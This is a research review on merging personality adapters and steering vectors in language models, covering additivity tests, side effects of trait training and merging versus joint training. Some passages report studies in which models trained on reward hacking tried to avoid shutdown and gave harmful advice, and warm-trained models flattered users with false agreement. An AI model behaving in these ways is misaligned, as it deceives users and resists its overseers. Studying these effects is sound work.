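The researchers merged all 32 combinations of high and low on the five traits, applying each at strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They stopped at 0.4 because the models became worse at following instructions once the five strengths added up to more than 2.0. Baines and colleagues found nearly the same limit with different training data and a different test of ability. The limit is lower than one would expect if the five changes were unrelated. A single vector at strength 2.0 did no such damage, and five vectors of the same length at right angles, each at strength 0.4, move the weights less than half as far as that single vector. A component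 shared by all five changes would explain the low limit, because it would grow with the sum of the strengths.

Control was weaker in the merged models:

| Method | Average correlation between intended and rated trait |
|---|---|
| Plain sum of five vectors | 0.58 |
| TIES | 0.58 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 |
| Plain sum with DARE | 0.65 |
| Describing the traits in the prompt | 0.83 |

TIES made no difference, which suggests that opposite signs on individual weights were not the main problem. The prompting result shows that a model can express five chosen traits at once and that the rating method can detect them, so the weaker control after merging is a limit of the merge. However, the gap depended on the measure. When Sun and colleagues counted trait-related words in the models' self-descriptions, the correlation with the intended traits was 0.30 for the plain sum with DARE and 0.29 for prompting.

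The correlation may have fallen from above 0.9 for single vectors to 0.58 for merged ones because of the narrower range of strengths tested. Sun and colleagues tested single vectors up to 2.0 in both directions, but merged ones only up to 0.4. If the noise in the ratings stays the same, narrowing the range this much lowers a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.4, even if the traits never affect each other. The results therefore show that five merged traits remain partly controllable, but not whether their effects add.

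### Ten mixtures that missed the prediction

The other 2026 project tested numerical predictions based on additivity. Its researchers trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, including 100 for adjectives that psychologists use as markers of the Big Five. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft write-up from September, concludes that "behavioural effects of mixtures do not add". The project also has a website and a wiki of working records, but apparently no finished paper, so the results may still change.

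For this test, the project used an axis for each trait instead of merging single adapters. According to *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*, a page of the wiki, the researchers built each axis by averaging the adapters for adjectives at the trait's high end, subtracting the average of those at its low end, and scaling the result to a standard length. The axes are named extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and intellect (close to openness).

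*Additivity of the Big Five steering axes*, another page of the wiki, describes the test. The researchers made ten mixtures, nine of two axes and one of three, and added each to the model's weights at doses of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A negative dose reverses the whole mixture. They left out stronger doses because at a dose of 4 the model repeated itself on most prompts. The model answered 24 open-ended prompts for each mixture and dose, for a total of 1,200 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each answer from 1 to 7 on the five traits without being told which mixture had produced it.

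Write d_A for the list of five changes in average rating that axis A causes alone, and d_AB for the changes that the mixture causes. The deviation from additivity is

r = d_AB − (d_A + d_B)

The researchers divided the length of r by the length of the predicted change, d_A + d_B. The median ratio over the 40 combinations of mixture and non-zero dose was 53%. The median length of r was 0.78 rating points, about 2.5 times their estimate of the judge's noise, 0.32. They had decided beforehand that the mixtures would pass only if they matched the prediction to within that noise, so the mixtures failed.

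| Mixture | Dose −2 | Dose −1 | Dose +1 | Dose +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion + intellect | 30% | 11% | 51% | 32% |
| Conscientiousness + emotional stability | 15% | 33% | 65% | 53% |
| Extraversion + conscientiousness | 37% | 52% | 61% | 39% |
| Agreeableness + conscientiousness | 40% | 58% | 184% | 58% |
| Extraversion + emotional stability | 53% | 138% | 145% | 65% |
| Extraversion + agreeableness + intellect | 50% | 71% | 60% | 52% |
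| Agreeableness − intellect | 71% | 48% | 72% | 47% |
| Extraversion − conscientiousness | 146% | 117% | 55% | 121% |

At doses of ±2, only the extraversion-minus-conscientiousness mixture produces deviations above 100%. At ±1, there are four such deviations, three of them from mixtures in which both axes have the same sign. The summary on the project's website is nevertheless that reinforcing mixtures compose and opposing ones do not. That conclusion rests on one clear failure among only two opposing mixtures, a limitation noted in the wiki.

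The contrast between extraversion plus conscientiousness and extraversion minus conscientiousness is still striking because both mixtures use the same two axes. The researchers took it as a sign of curvature, since the sign should not matter in a flat space. But the second-order interaction τ_AᵀHτ_B is the same size whatever the sign of B, so this simple kind of curvature wouldn't produce the contrast either. Opposing mixtures may instead have a smaller predicted change, which makes any given deviation a larger percentage of that change, or the ratings may be near a ceiling in one direction.

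### A missing factor of √2

The 53% also depends on how the researchers calculated the prediction. They rescaled each mixture so that its coefficients had a combined length of 1, to avoid comparing single axes with larger changes. A mixture of two axes at dose α is then

α(A + B)/√2

and contains only 71% of each. If the model's behaviour were perfectly linear in the weights, this mixture would produce 71% of d_A + d_B. Comparing it with the full sum gives a deviation of

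1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29%

For three axes, the mixture contains 1/√3, or about 58%, of each, so the deviation is about 42%. To avoid this error, the prediction needs the same rescaling as the mixture.

The wiki gives the prediction as d_A + d_B and doesn't mention the researchers rescaling it. Their criterion for success has the same problem. It requires a mixture "at matched norm" to change behaviour by the sum of what each axis changes alone, and a perfectly linear model would fail that test. The script may still have rescaled the prediction, which the researchers could check by recalculating the 40 percentages from the saved answers and ratings.

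Three of the 40 deviations are below 29%, the smallest being 11%, but this doesn't show that the script rescaled the prediction. Trait ratings often level off as the dose rises, so 71% of a dose can produce well over 71% of its effect. Noise could also have lowered a few of the values.

A similar question affects the opposing mixtures. The wiki does not specify whether the researchers predicted the effect of extraversion minus conscientiousness from the measured effect of reversing the conscientiousness axis, or by changing the sign of the forward axis's effect. The two methods would give very different predictions, because the model already scored 5.7 out of 7 for conscientiousness and had little room to rise. Along a closely related direction that the project calls Competence, a dose of 2 raised the conscientiousness rating by 0.7 points, while a dose of −2 lowered it by 3.5. If the script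 changed the sign, it would have predicted a fall of 0.7 where the measured fall is 3.5, and the poor result for the worst mixture in the table could be partly a calculation error.

### Noise in the deviation

The comparison with judge noise also makes the failure look clearer than it is. The noise estimate of 0.32 comes from the ratings at dose 0, where the model is the same whatever the mixture, so any spread reflects the judge. This estimate appears to describe the error in one set of average ratings, but the deviation combines several sets and is therefore noisier. If the errors are independent, noise alone would produce a typical deviation of about 0.55 to 0.63, depending on how precisely the researchers know the unchanged model's ratings. The median deviation of 0.78 is only 1.2 to 1.4 times that.

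Even this may understate the noise. The model always chose its most probable next token, so at dose 0 it gave the same answer every time it saw a given prompt. At other doses, a tiny weight change could alter one early token and change the rest of the answer, adding variation that the ratings at dose 0 can't contain. About 59% of the answers also stopped mid-sentence at the 512-token limit, according to the *Behaviour* page of the Personality in weight space website.

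The missing factor and the noise could together explain the whole median deviation. The typical predicted change was about 1.5 points. If the script did not rescale this prediction, a perfectly linear model would deviate from it by about 0.43 points, and noise would raise that to between 0.70 and 0.77, almost exactly what the researchers found. If the script did rescale it, the noise is a little smaller, and a real departure from linearity of roughly 40% of the predicted change remains. The headline result is therefore compatible with both a linear model and a strongly nonlinear one.

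When the dose is halved, the deviation as a share of the predicted effect should halve if it comes from a second-order interaction, double if it comes from noise, and stay the same if it comes from a missing scale factor. Across all the mixtures, the median deviation rises from 51% at doses of ±2 to 60% at ±1, which suggests a scale error and noise more than an interaction. For extraversion minus conscientiousness, the average deviation instead falls from 134% to 86%, so this mixture is the best candidate in the data for a real interaction, as long as the researchers predicted its effect correctly.

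The project also has evidence of non-additivity that doesn't depend on a judge, and so can't be due to a ceiling on the judge's scale. For 16 traits, the researchers gave the model the written description of a character, the adapter trained from that description, or both, and measured how far the model's activations moved in the direction of that trait. If the movement from the description alone is set to 1.00, the adapter alone produced 0.70 and the two together produced 1.18, less than their sum of 1.70. So two pushes toward the same trait can have diminishing returns inside the model. Pushes toward different traits may combine differently.

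### Adding traits by steering

Researchers who steer models disagree in much the same way. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that trait vectors combine as simple arithmetic suggests. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" gave a model that scored high on both extraversion and agreeableness. The extraversion score is the better evidence, because the model's answers already scored 91 out of 100 for compassion without steering. Subtracting the compassion vector was more informative, and it lowered agreeableness while extraversion stayed high. But these tests checked only whether each trait moved in the expected direction, so they would still pass if combining the vectors halved each effect.

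Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that separately trained personality vectors fail when stacked. They add each trait's vector at a different layer, so later vectors act on activations that earlier ones have shifted, which they were not trained to handle. To address this, they train each new vector on a mixture of shifted and unshifted activations. Vectors trained this way could make Llama-3-8B extraverted, disagreeable and neurotic at once. They left separately trained vectors out of this test because those made the model incoherent before changing its traits much. Their explanation for the failure would also apply to merged adapters, since each adapter was trained in a model without the other.

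*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* is often cited on the same side, but it steered one trait at a time, so it shows large off-target effects, not interactions. When Llama-3-8B was steered toward high or low openness, the difference between the two settings on a five-point scale was 3.1 points for openness and −3.5 for neuroticism, so the untargeted trait moved more than the targeted one. Removing all overlap between the trait directions changed these figures only to 2.9 and −3.0, and the model's answers became less fluent.

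*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a direction for each combination of traits directly, then measures how much of that direction the single-trait directions explain. This avoids assuming that single-trait directions are enough to construct the combinations. The same approach would work for adapters, by training one jointly on each combination and measuring how much of it the single-trait adapters explain.

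### The same pair with opposite verdicts

Baines and colleagues present low conscientiousness with high extraversion as a successful example. The ten-mixture test included the same combination, as extraversion minus conscientiousness at a positive dose, and it deviated from the prediction by 55% at a dose of 1 and 121% at a dose of 2. Both results could be correct, because the two projects tested for different things.

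Baines and colleagues looked mainly at the two traits they had trained for and accepted scores that were close. The ten-mixture test combined all five traits in one number and required scores to match within the judge's noise. In the invented example below, the same merged model passes the first standard and fails the second.

| | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Openness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
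|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-extraversion adapter | +2.0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Low-conscientiousness adapter | 0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Sum | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Merged model | +1.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.6 |

Both targeted traits changed by 90% of the predicted amount, which most people would call approximately additive. But the other three traits were each off by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and the deviation over all five was 44% of the predicted change. Baines and colleagues themselves found the three untargeted traits harder to predict. The ten-mixture record does not break down its deviations by trait, so it can't show whether the targeted traits were also close to their predicted values.

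The difference in threshold probably explains much of the disagreement, but the experiments also differ in other ways. One used trained adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the other used axes averaged over about twenty adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model. A mixture at a dose of 2 changed the weights about as much as one adapter, whereas adding two full-strength adapters at right angles changes them 1.4 times as much. Based on size alone, the ten mixtures should have had the smaller interactions. But averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each adapter, so a change of the same size may affect the trait more when made along an averaged axis.

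The results for single adapters conflict much less. The 134-adapter project trained ten more on Qwen3.5-4B, using the character descriptions from *Persona Cartography*. All ten changed their target trait in the intended direction, and eight changed it more than any other trait. This makes it less likely that the opposite conclusions about merging come from adapters that work in one model and fail in the other.

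### An experiment that could decide

The ten extra adapters are well suited to a decisive test because they don't need to be averaged into axes. They form 40 pairs, excluding those that combine the high and low versions of the same trait. An experimenter could merge every pair at full strength and at half strength, without rescaling, and compare each merge with the same two adapters measured alone at those strengths. The predictions would then need no assumption about scale, and those for merges that lower a trait would use the measured effect of the adapter trained to lower it.

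With 24 prompts for each merged model, the test needs 1,920 answers, plus 480 for the single adapters, or twice as many as the ten-mixture test. That would not be precise enough, because the judge's noise in the ten-mixture test was between 0.11 and 0.21 points per trait, which would give each interaction a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.4 points. Using 240 prompts would reduce the standard error to roughly 0.07 to 0.13 points, small enough to detect an interaction of 0.4 points on any of the five traits. The experimenter should also sample several answers to each prompt, so that the noise estimate covers variation in the model's writing as well as in the judging. The test also needs a control adapter and adapters from at least two training runs.

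The experimenter should report targeted and untargeted traits separately and set a tolerance for each in advance, such as 20% of the predicted change. If the additive view is right, the full-strength pairs should fall within the tolerance on all five traits. Interactions that shrink to about a quarter of their size at half strength would suggest curvature, which a developer could manage with weaker doses. If large interactions appear only in pairs that push a rating close to the end of its scale, the judge's scale is the more likely cause. The experimenter could check this with prompts on which the unchanged model scores near the middle.

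The 40 pairs would also test the shared-character view, which predicts larger interactions between traits that rarely occur together in one person. Someone would need to rank the pairs by how common they are before seeing the results, and could then compare rare pairs, such as high agreeableness with low conscientiousness, with more common ones.

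## Does training one trait leave the others alone?

Even when separately trained changes add perfectly, merging them also combines their side effects on other traits. The usefulness of merged dispositions therefore depends partly on how well training can change one trait without affecting others.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). The training data were 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

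The warm models made more errors on all four tasks. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, with an average of 7.4. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than the average on plain questions.

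The 11-point gap suggests that warmth increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. But part of the widening may come from measuring errors in percentage points. The researchers estimated that warmth raises the log-odds of an error by 0.43 on average, which would increase an error rate from 20% to 28%, or from 40% to 51%. The original models also made more errors when users suggested a wrong answer, so warmth would add more percentage points on those questions even if its effect in log-odds stayed the same.

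Fine-tuning in general does not seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these tests would therefore have missed most of the damage.

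The training may have encouraged sycophancy more directly than the word "warmth" suggests. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to sound like a very close friend and to validate the user's feelings. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one of the resulting models apologised for an earlier mix-up that had never happened, told the user they were right, and wrongly named John Swinney instead of Alex Salmond. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as answers from skilled therapists, but have not tested whether this would preserve accuracy.

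They also put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of three original models. Errors rose again, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so this increase cannot come from a conflict between weight changes. The shared-character view can explain it, because warm speakers in human writing often soften or avoid unwelcome truths, and a model that imitates them may do the same.

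### Answer style, abstention and financial warnings

Even training that targets only the form of answers can change other behavior. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to give short, conversational answers in Korean instead of long lists. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the share of answers with bullet points fell from 97% to under 1%. The model's caution about social groups and financial advice also changed, though the training did not target either.

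Han measured the first with KoBBQ, a test that includes questions about people from different social groups where the text does not contain the answer. The correct response is "unknown", but the untrained model named someone 18.6% of the time. To separate the effect of style from that of fine-tuning, Han trained models on the same 519 prompts with the same settings and changed only the answers. The table shows the change in the rate of naming someone, in percentage points, over three training runs for each kind of answer.

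| Answers used for training | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short, rewritten in the new style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original long answers | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Original answers cut to the short length | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

The top two rows differ by 2.34 points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.60). This difference must come from the form of the answers, because nothing else varied. Comparing the style-trained models only with the untrained one would have hidden most of the effect, and two of the three runs would have been indistinguishable from no change. The long answers came from the same model that Han was training, so even fine-tuning a model on its own kind of writing can shift its behaviour.

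The experiment does not show which feature of the form is responsible. Cutting the long answers short also removed most of their clarifying questions and more than half of their hedges. Han therefore wrote short answers that kept both, but the results varied too much across the three runs on those answers to identify the responsible feature.

Han also worked out how the change affected stereotyped answers. If A is the share of questions on which a model names someone, and L is the share of those answers that match a stereotype, then stereotyped answers make up S = A × L of the total. The change in S splits exactly into two parts:

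ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL

In the style-trained model that Han used for later experiments, total stereotyping (S) rose from 16.02% before training to 17.16% after. Nearly all of this increase, 1.13 points, came from the model naming someone more often, and only 0.01 points came from a larger share of those answers being stereotyped. A tester who looked only at S could have mistaken the model's greater readiness to answer for greater prejudice. But the original and trained models answered different sets of questions, so, as Han points out, the 0.01-point figure does not prove that their underlying preferences were the same.

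The effect on financial advice was much larger. Han checked investment answers for warnings based on Korean industry rules, such as that the customer may lose money. A strict automatic detector found 27.6% of the expected warnings in the untrained model's answers and 6.1% after style training. A looser detector also found a drop of about 22 points.

Most of that loss disappeared when Han asked both models for answers of the same length. At 100 or 200 characters the gap was indistinguishable from zero, and at 400 or 800 it was between 3 and 5 points. The style-trained model probably left out most of the warnings because its answers were short. Short answers can still contain them, since further training on answers that included the warnings raised the warning rate at least 60 points above the untrained model's at every requested length. However, the test software did not verify which model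 had produced the investment answers, and Han could not check this afterwards.

Requesting answers of a set length is a better check than adjusting for length in a regression, because length is itself a result of the training. When Han tried a regression, the apparent effect of style training reversed. Ibrahim and colleagues used a regression for their warm models, whose answers were also shorter than the originals'. The adjustment reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Their conclusion would be stronger if they had compared answers of the same requested length.

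Preference training to make the Korean model more cautious about social groups also caused it to insert fragments of Chinese into answers on unrelated subjects. The share of answers containing non-Korean script rose from 4.9% to 20.7%.

### What single personality adapters do to other traits

For personality adapters, the side effects can be as large as the intended change. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), from the wiki of the 134-adapter project, gives the full results for the project's ten extra adapters based on *Persona Cartography*. It reports each change as a share of the room left on the judge's 7-point scale. The table converts these shares back into points for the five adapters meant to raise a trait.

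| Adapter meant to raise | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +1.8 | +0.9 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Agreeableness | +0.2 | +1.4 | −1.2 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Emotional stability | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Intellect | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
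| Sum of all five | +1.5 | +1.6 | −4.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 |

If a developer merged all five adapters at full strength to raise every trait, and their effects added perfectly, conscientiousness would fall from 5.6 to 1.4, almost the bottom of the scale, and emotional stability would not change. In practice, ratings would probably level off before falling that far, and each row is based on just 24 answers from one adapter.

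The choice of scale also affects how specific an adapter's effect looks. The intellect adapter raised intellect by 68% of the possible increase and lowered conscientiousness by 35% of the possible decrease, so intellect changed most on this scale. In points, however, conscientiousness fell by more than intellect rose, because the untrained model scored high on both traits and had much more room to fall than to rise.

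Eight of the ten adapters targeted traits other than conscientiousness, and all eight lowered it. Likewise, all eight adapters that targeted traits other than intellect lowered intellect. High starting scores may explain this, since almost any disturbance could lower them. The training procedure may also have changed the model in ways unrelated to the target trait.

### What the training procedure adds

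In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues tested how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologised after a user wrongly objected to its answer. The control adapter increased these mistaken apologies almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. The increase therefore came largely from the training procedure, but without the control, a tester would have attributed it to agreeableness.

The researchers on the 134-adapter project found part of the procedure's effect in the weights. They followed Maiya and colleagues' two-stage method and produced a separate adapter from the second stage, which fine-tunes the model on its own reflections and conversations. Personality in weight space reports that, on average, 15.1% of a second-stage adapter's squared norm lies along a single direction, the mean of all 134 (*Stage two*). The cosine between an adapter and this direction averages 0.389,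 with a standard deviation of only 0.031 (*Structure of the stage-two adapter space*), so adapters for very different traits contained nearly the same proportion of it.

*What the stage-two shared direction does* reports the effect of adding the common direction alone to the original model. At the largest dose, 46% of answers began in the first person as a character, compared with none before, and the share with headings or lists fell from 96% to 46%. When asked about breaking a promise, the model now described the speaker's own guilt instead of giving advice. As a control, the researchers combined the same adapters with half of the signs reversed, which nearly cancelled the common direction. Adding this combination to the model had no clear effect.

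The common direction grows faster than anything else when such adapters are summed. Suppose each adapter has a norm of 1 and a share c of its squared norm lies along the common direction u. The remainder points along rᵢ, which is at right angles to u and to every other adapter's remainder:

ΔWᵢ = √c u + √(1 − c) rᵢ

In the sum of n adapters, the common parts line up, so their combined length is n√c and its square is n²c. The remainders are at right angles, so only their squares add, which gives n(1 − c). The common share of the total is then

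n²c / (n²c + n(1 − c)) = nc / (nc + 1 − c)

| Adapters in the sum | Share of squared norm along the common direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 64% |

When five adapters are added together, almost half of the squared weight change comes from the part they have in common, which nobody intended to train. Averaging the adapters instead would not reduce that share, because it shrinks the common and trait-specific parts by the same factor. This estimate assumes that the trait-specific parts are at right angles to each other, which is reasonable here because, with the common part removed, the cosines between adapters had a standard deviation of only 0.037.

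The steering experiment suggests how this would look to a user. At a dose of 1, no answers began in character and 92% still used headings or lists. At a dose of 4, nearly half began in character. The project's finished personas combine the first-stage adapter with the second-stage adapter at a quarter of its strength, and each contains a dose of about 0.78 of the common direction. Merging five at full strength would give a dose of 3.9, so a side effect too small to notice in any single persona could become obvious in the merge. Merging them at 40% strength would give a dose of about 1.6, where the effect should still be small.

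Most of the common direction comes from the training procedure rather than from having a personality. The researchers repeated the second stage five times using a description of an assistant with no distinctive character. The cosine between these adapters and the common direction averaged 0.30, or 78% of the figure for the trait adapters. The project had no control fine-tuned on other text from the model, so it is unclear whether any fine-tuning on a model's own text would produce this direction too.

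The 47% figure also depends on where training starts. All 134 second-stage adapters began with the same random values in one of their thin matrices. Adapters for different traits had an average cosine of 0.145 when they shared those values, but only 0.014 when they did not. A common direction would therefore barely build up in the weights if the adapters started from different values.

The adapters' effects on the model could still build up. The two training stages used different random values, and their common directions had a cosine of zero in the weights. But the average changes the two stages made to the model's activations had a cosine of 0.55, and adding either direction alone moved the text toward first-person speech. In the activations, the common part makes up about 67% of the squared change from a single second-stage adapter. If the adapters' changes add and the remainders are again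 at right angles, the common part would make up 91% of the squared change from five adapters.

### Cancelling the common part

Subtracting the low-trait adapter from the high-trait adapter should remove whatever the training procedure added to both. If the high-trait adapter is p + t and the low-trait adapter is p − t, where p is the procedure's effect and t is the trait's, the difference is 2t.

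*OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* supports this for some traits. Its trait axes are differences of this kind. Adding the intellect axis raised intellect by 74% of the available room and lowered the other four traits by 3% to 9%. The adapters for high-intellect adjectives, used one at a time, changed the weights by about the same amount, but they raised intellect by 27% on average and lowered the others by 6% to 16%. Using the axis instead of single adapters raised the ratio of the intended change to the average side effect from 1.8 to 6.8 for extraversion, but lowered it slightly for agreeableness, from 4.2 to 3.8.

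Reversing the axes isolated the traits less well. The reversed intellect axis lowered intellect by 50% and conscientiousness by 42%, so some side effects seem to come from the traits themselves, at least as the judge rates them. Baines and colleagues tried another correction, shifting their adapters along a direction that separated all ten from the untrained model, but the adapters then stopped producing their traits. A direction common to many adapters may still help each one produce its trait.

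### Side effects on safety

Trait adapters can also change how a model handles dangerous requests, and a trait's name does not reliably predict the result. When Baines and colleagues lowered agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model complied with more harmful requests on a test called CoCoNot, even though their definition of agreeableness included compliance. The definition also included altruism, and a model with less concern for others might be more willing to help someone cause harm. A developer who lowered agreeableness to make a model less sycophantic could therefore make it more dangerous.

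No single adapter in *Persona Cartography* protected the model against jailbreaks without making it refuse more harmless requests. The merged agreeableness and conscientiousness adapters discussed earlier did better than either alone, which suggests developers can sometimes use one adapter to offset another's side effects. They would have to test for this directly, because neither adapter's training data targeted jailbreaks.

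### Training that left personality mostly unchanged

Some narrow training has had little measurable effect on personality. The clearest example is training on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. *School of Reward Hacks* found that fine-tuning on harmless examples of reward hacking also led models to give harmful advice and try to avoid being shut down. The 134-adapter project fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the same dataset and, as a control, on matched honest examples, but a judge's ratings of the two models on the five personality traits differed little.

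According to Personality in weight space, the model trained on reward hacking scored 0.39 points lower on conscientiousness and 0.36 lower on agreeableness than the control. The other three traits differed by less than 0.2 points. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for testing five traits, and the smallest corrected p-value was 0.11.

This is weak evidence that the training was clean. The test used only 24 prompts, so it could easily have missed a change of a few tenths of a point. The researchers had included the experiment as a positive control, so they expected a change. *Behaviour and interventions* reports that both models moved along the project's personality factors only about 1% as far as a typical trait adapter, so there may have been little for the judge to detect. The five traits also do not directly cover harmful advice or resistance to shutdown,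 where the original study found its effects.

According to the same wiki page, reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the weights about half as much as a trait adapter does. The change matched no recognisable personality in the project's map of the weights, but the judge still detected a small shift in behaviour. Finding no recognisable personality in a weight change therefore does not show that the model behaves as before.

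*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* tested more directly for broader misalignment. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model to exploit coding tasks, and the behaviour spread to other kinds of task only to a limited extent. They found essentially no other misalignment in the model's descriptions of itself or in tests of its behaviour. They think the model learned a collection of tricks and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general disposition.

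## Does merging give the same model as training on everything together?

If separately trained changes add together, merging them should produce much the same model as joint training on all the data. Merging would then be more convenient, because a developer could reuse each change in other combinations. On the shared-character view, joint training could teach the model something a merge cannot, because examples from different subjects would act as evidence about one speaker while the model is still learning. A merge can only add up what the model learned from each set separately.

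### Rewarded soups

An early comparison of the two routes used reinforcement learning with reward models, which are networks that score answers roughly as people would. A developer who wants summaries to be both complete and factual might have one reward model for each quality, without knowing in advance how much each should count. The usual solution was to train a new model for every weighting of the two rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training just one model per reward, from the same start, and interpolating their weights:

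θ(soup) = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Moving λ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of trade-offs with no further training.

The researchers tested this on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. On news summaries, the soups scored better than a straight line between the two specialists' scores would predict, and about as well as a model trained jointly on the average of both rewards. They also compared the methods across the full range of trade-offs by measuring the area between each method's curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Joint training did better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367 for soups), while soups did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

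A merge can therefore match joint training, at least when the goal is a compromise. This is weaker than additivity, because a soup with λ = ½ contains only half of each change. If the rewards responded linearly to the weights, the soups' scores would lie on the straight line. Scores above the line mean that the response is curved in a way that favours averaging, for instance because half of a change produces most of its benefit.

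Rame and colleagues prove that soups are approximately optimal in a simplified case where the rewards are quadratic and the models' weights stay close together. A small example shows both why this works and how it can fail. Suppose that each reward is highest at its own specialist's weights and falls with the squared distance from them. If both rewards fall equally fast in every direction, joint training on their average ends exactly halfway between the specialists. If they fall at different rates, joint training sets each weight j to

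(aⱼθ_A,ⱼ + bⱼθ_B,ⱼ) / (aⱼ + bⱼ)

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the sensitivities of rewards A and B to that weight. In the table below, all weights start at zero.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sensitivity of reward A | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Sensitivity of reward B | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum of A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
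| Joint training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Scaling the sum by 0.9 would match joint training on the first two weights, but it would leave the third at zero. No pair of coefficients for A and B can match all three. Joint training has an advantage here because it can adjust each weight according to how much that weight matters to each reward.

### Mixing or merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

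Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging models with training on mixed data for the three values that developers most often name as goals. They used ten preference datasets and two starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For merging, they trained five models, one for each value and two for pairs of values. For mixing, they trained one model on all the data, using three different methods to set the proportions or filter the examples. The table gives the average percentage improvement over the starting model on the three values.

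| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing by rules of thumb | +3.9% | +0.2% |
| Mixing after filtering out conflicting data | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.6% | −0.2% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| TIES | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| The researchers' own merging method | +15.0% | +3.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing the training data, but their comparison favoured merging. They tried 13 merging methods and only three ways of mixing, so merging had more chances to produce the best result. On each starting model, only four of the 13 merges beat the best mixture.

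About three-quarters of the overall improvement from the researchers' own merge on Llama also came from one benchmark. The harmlessness score averages SaladBench, which tests safety, and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests. The merged model made fewer needless refusals, raising its OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3, while its SaladBench score slipped from 91.2 to 89.9. One of the five component models, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data, gained 9.7% by itself, slightly more than the rewarded soup of all five.

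Honesty and harmlessness training conflicted, most clearly in Mistral. From a starting honesty score of 62.2, honesty training raised Mistral to 65.2 and harmlessness training lowered it to 59.0. Neither mixing the training data nor merging models preserved the gain. All three mixtures scored about 62.0, and every merge scored lower, between 56.1 and 61.8. On Llama, however, eight of the 13 merges scored higher on honesty than any mixture, so these results don't establish that either method is generally better for honesty.

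A merged model can also lose one of two safety abilities almost completely. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, and another to refuse jailbreaks.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
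| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

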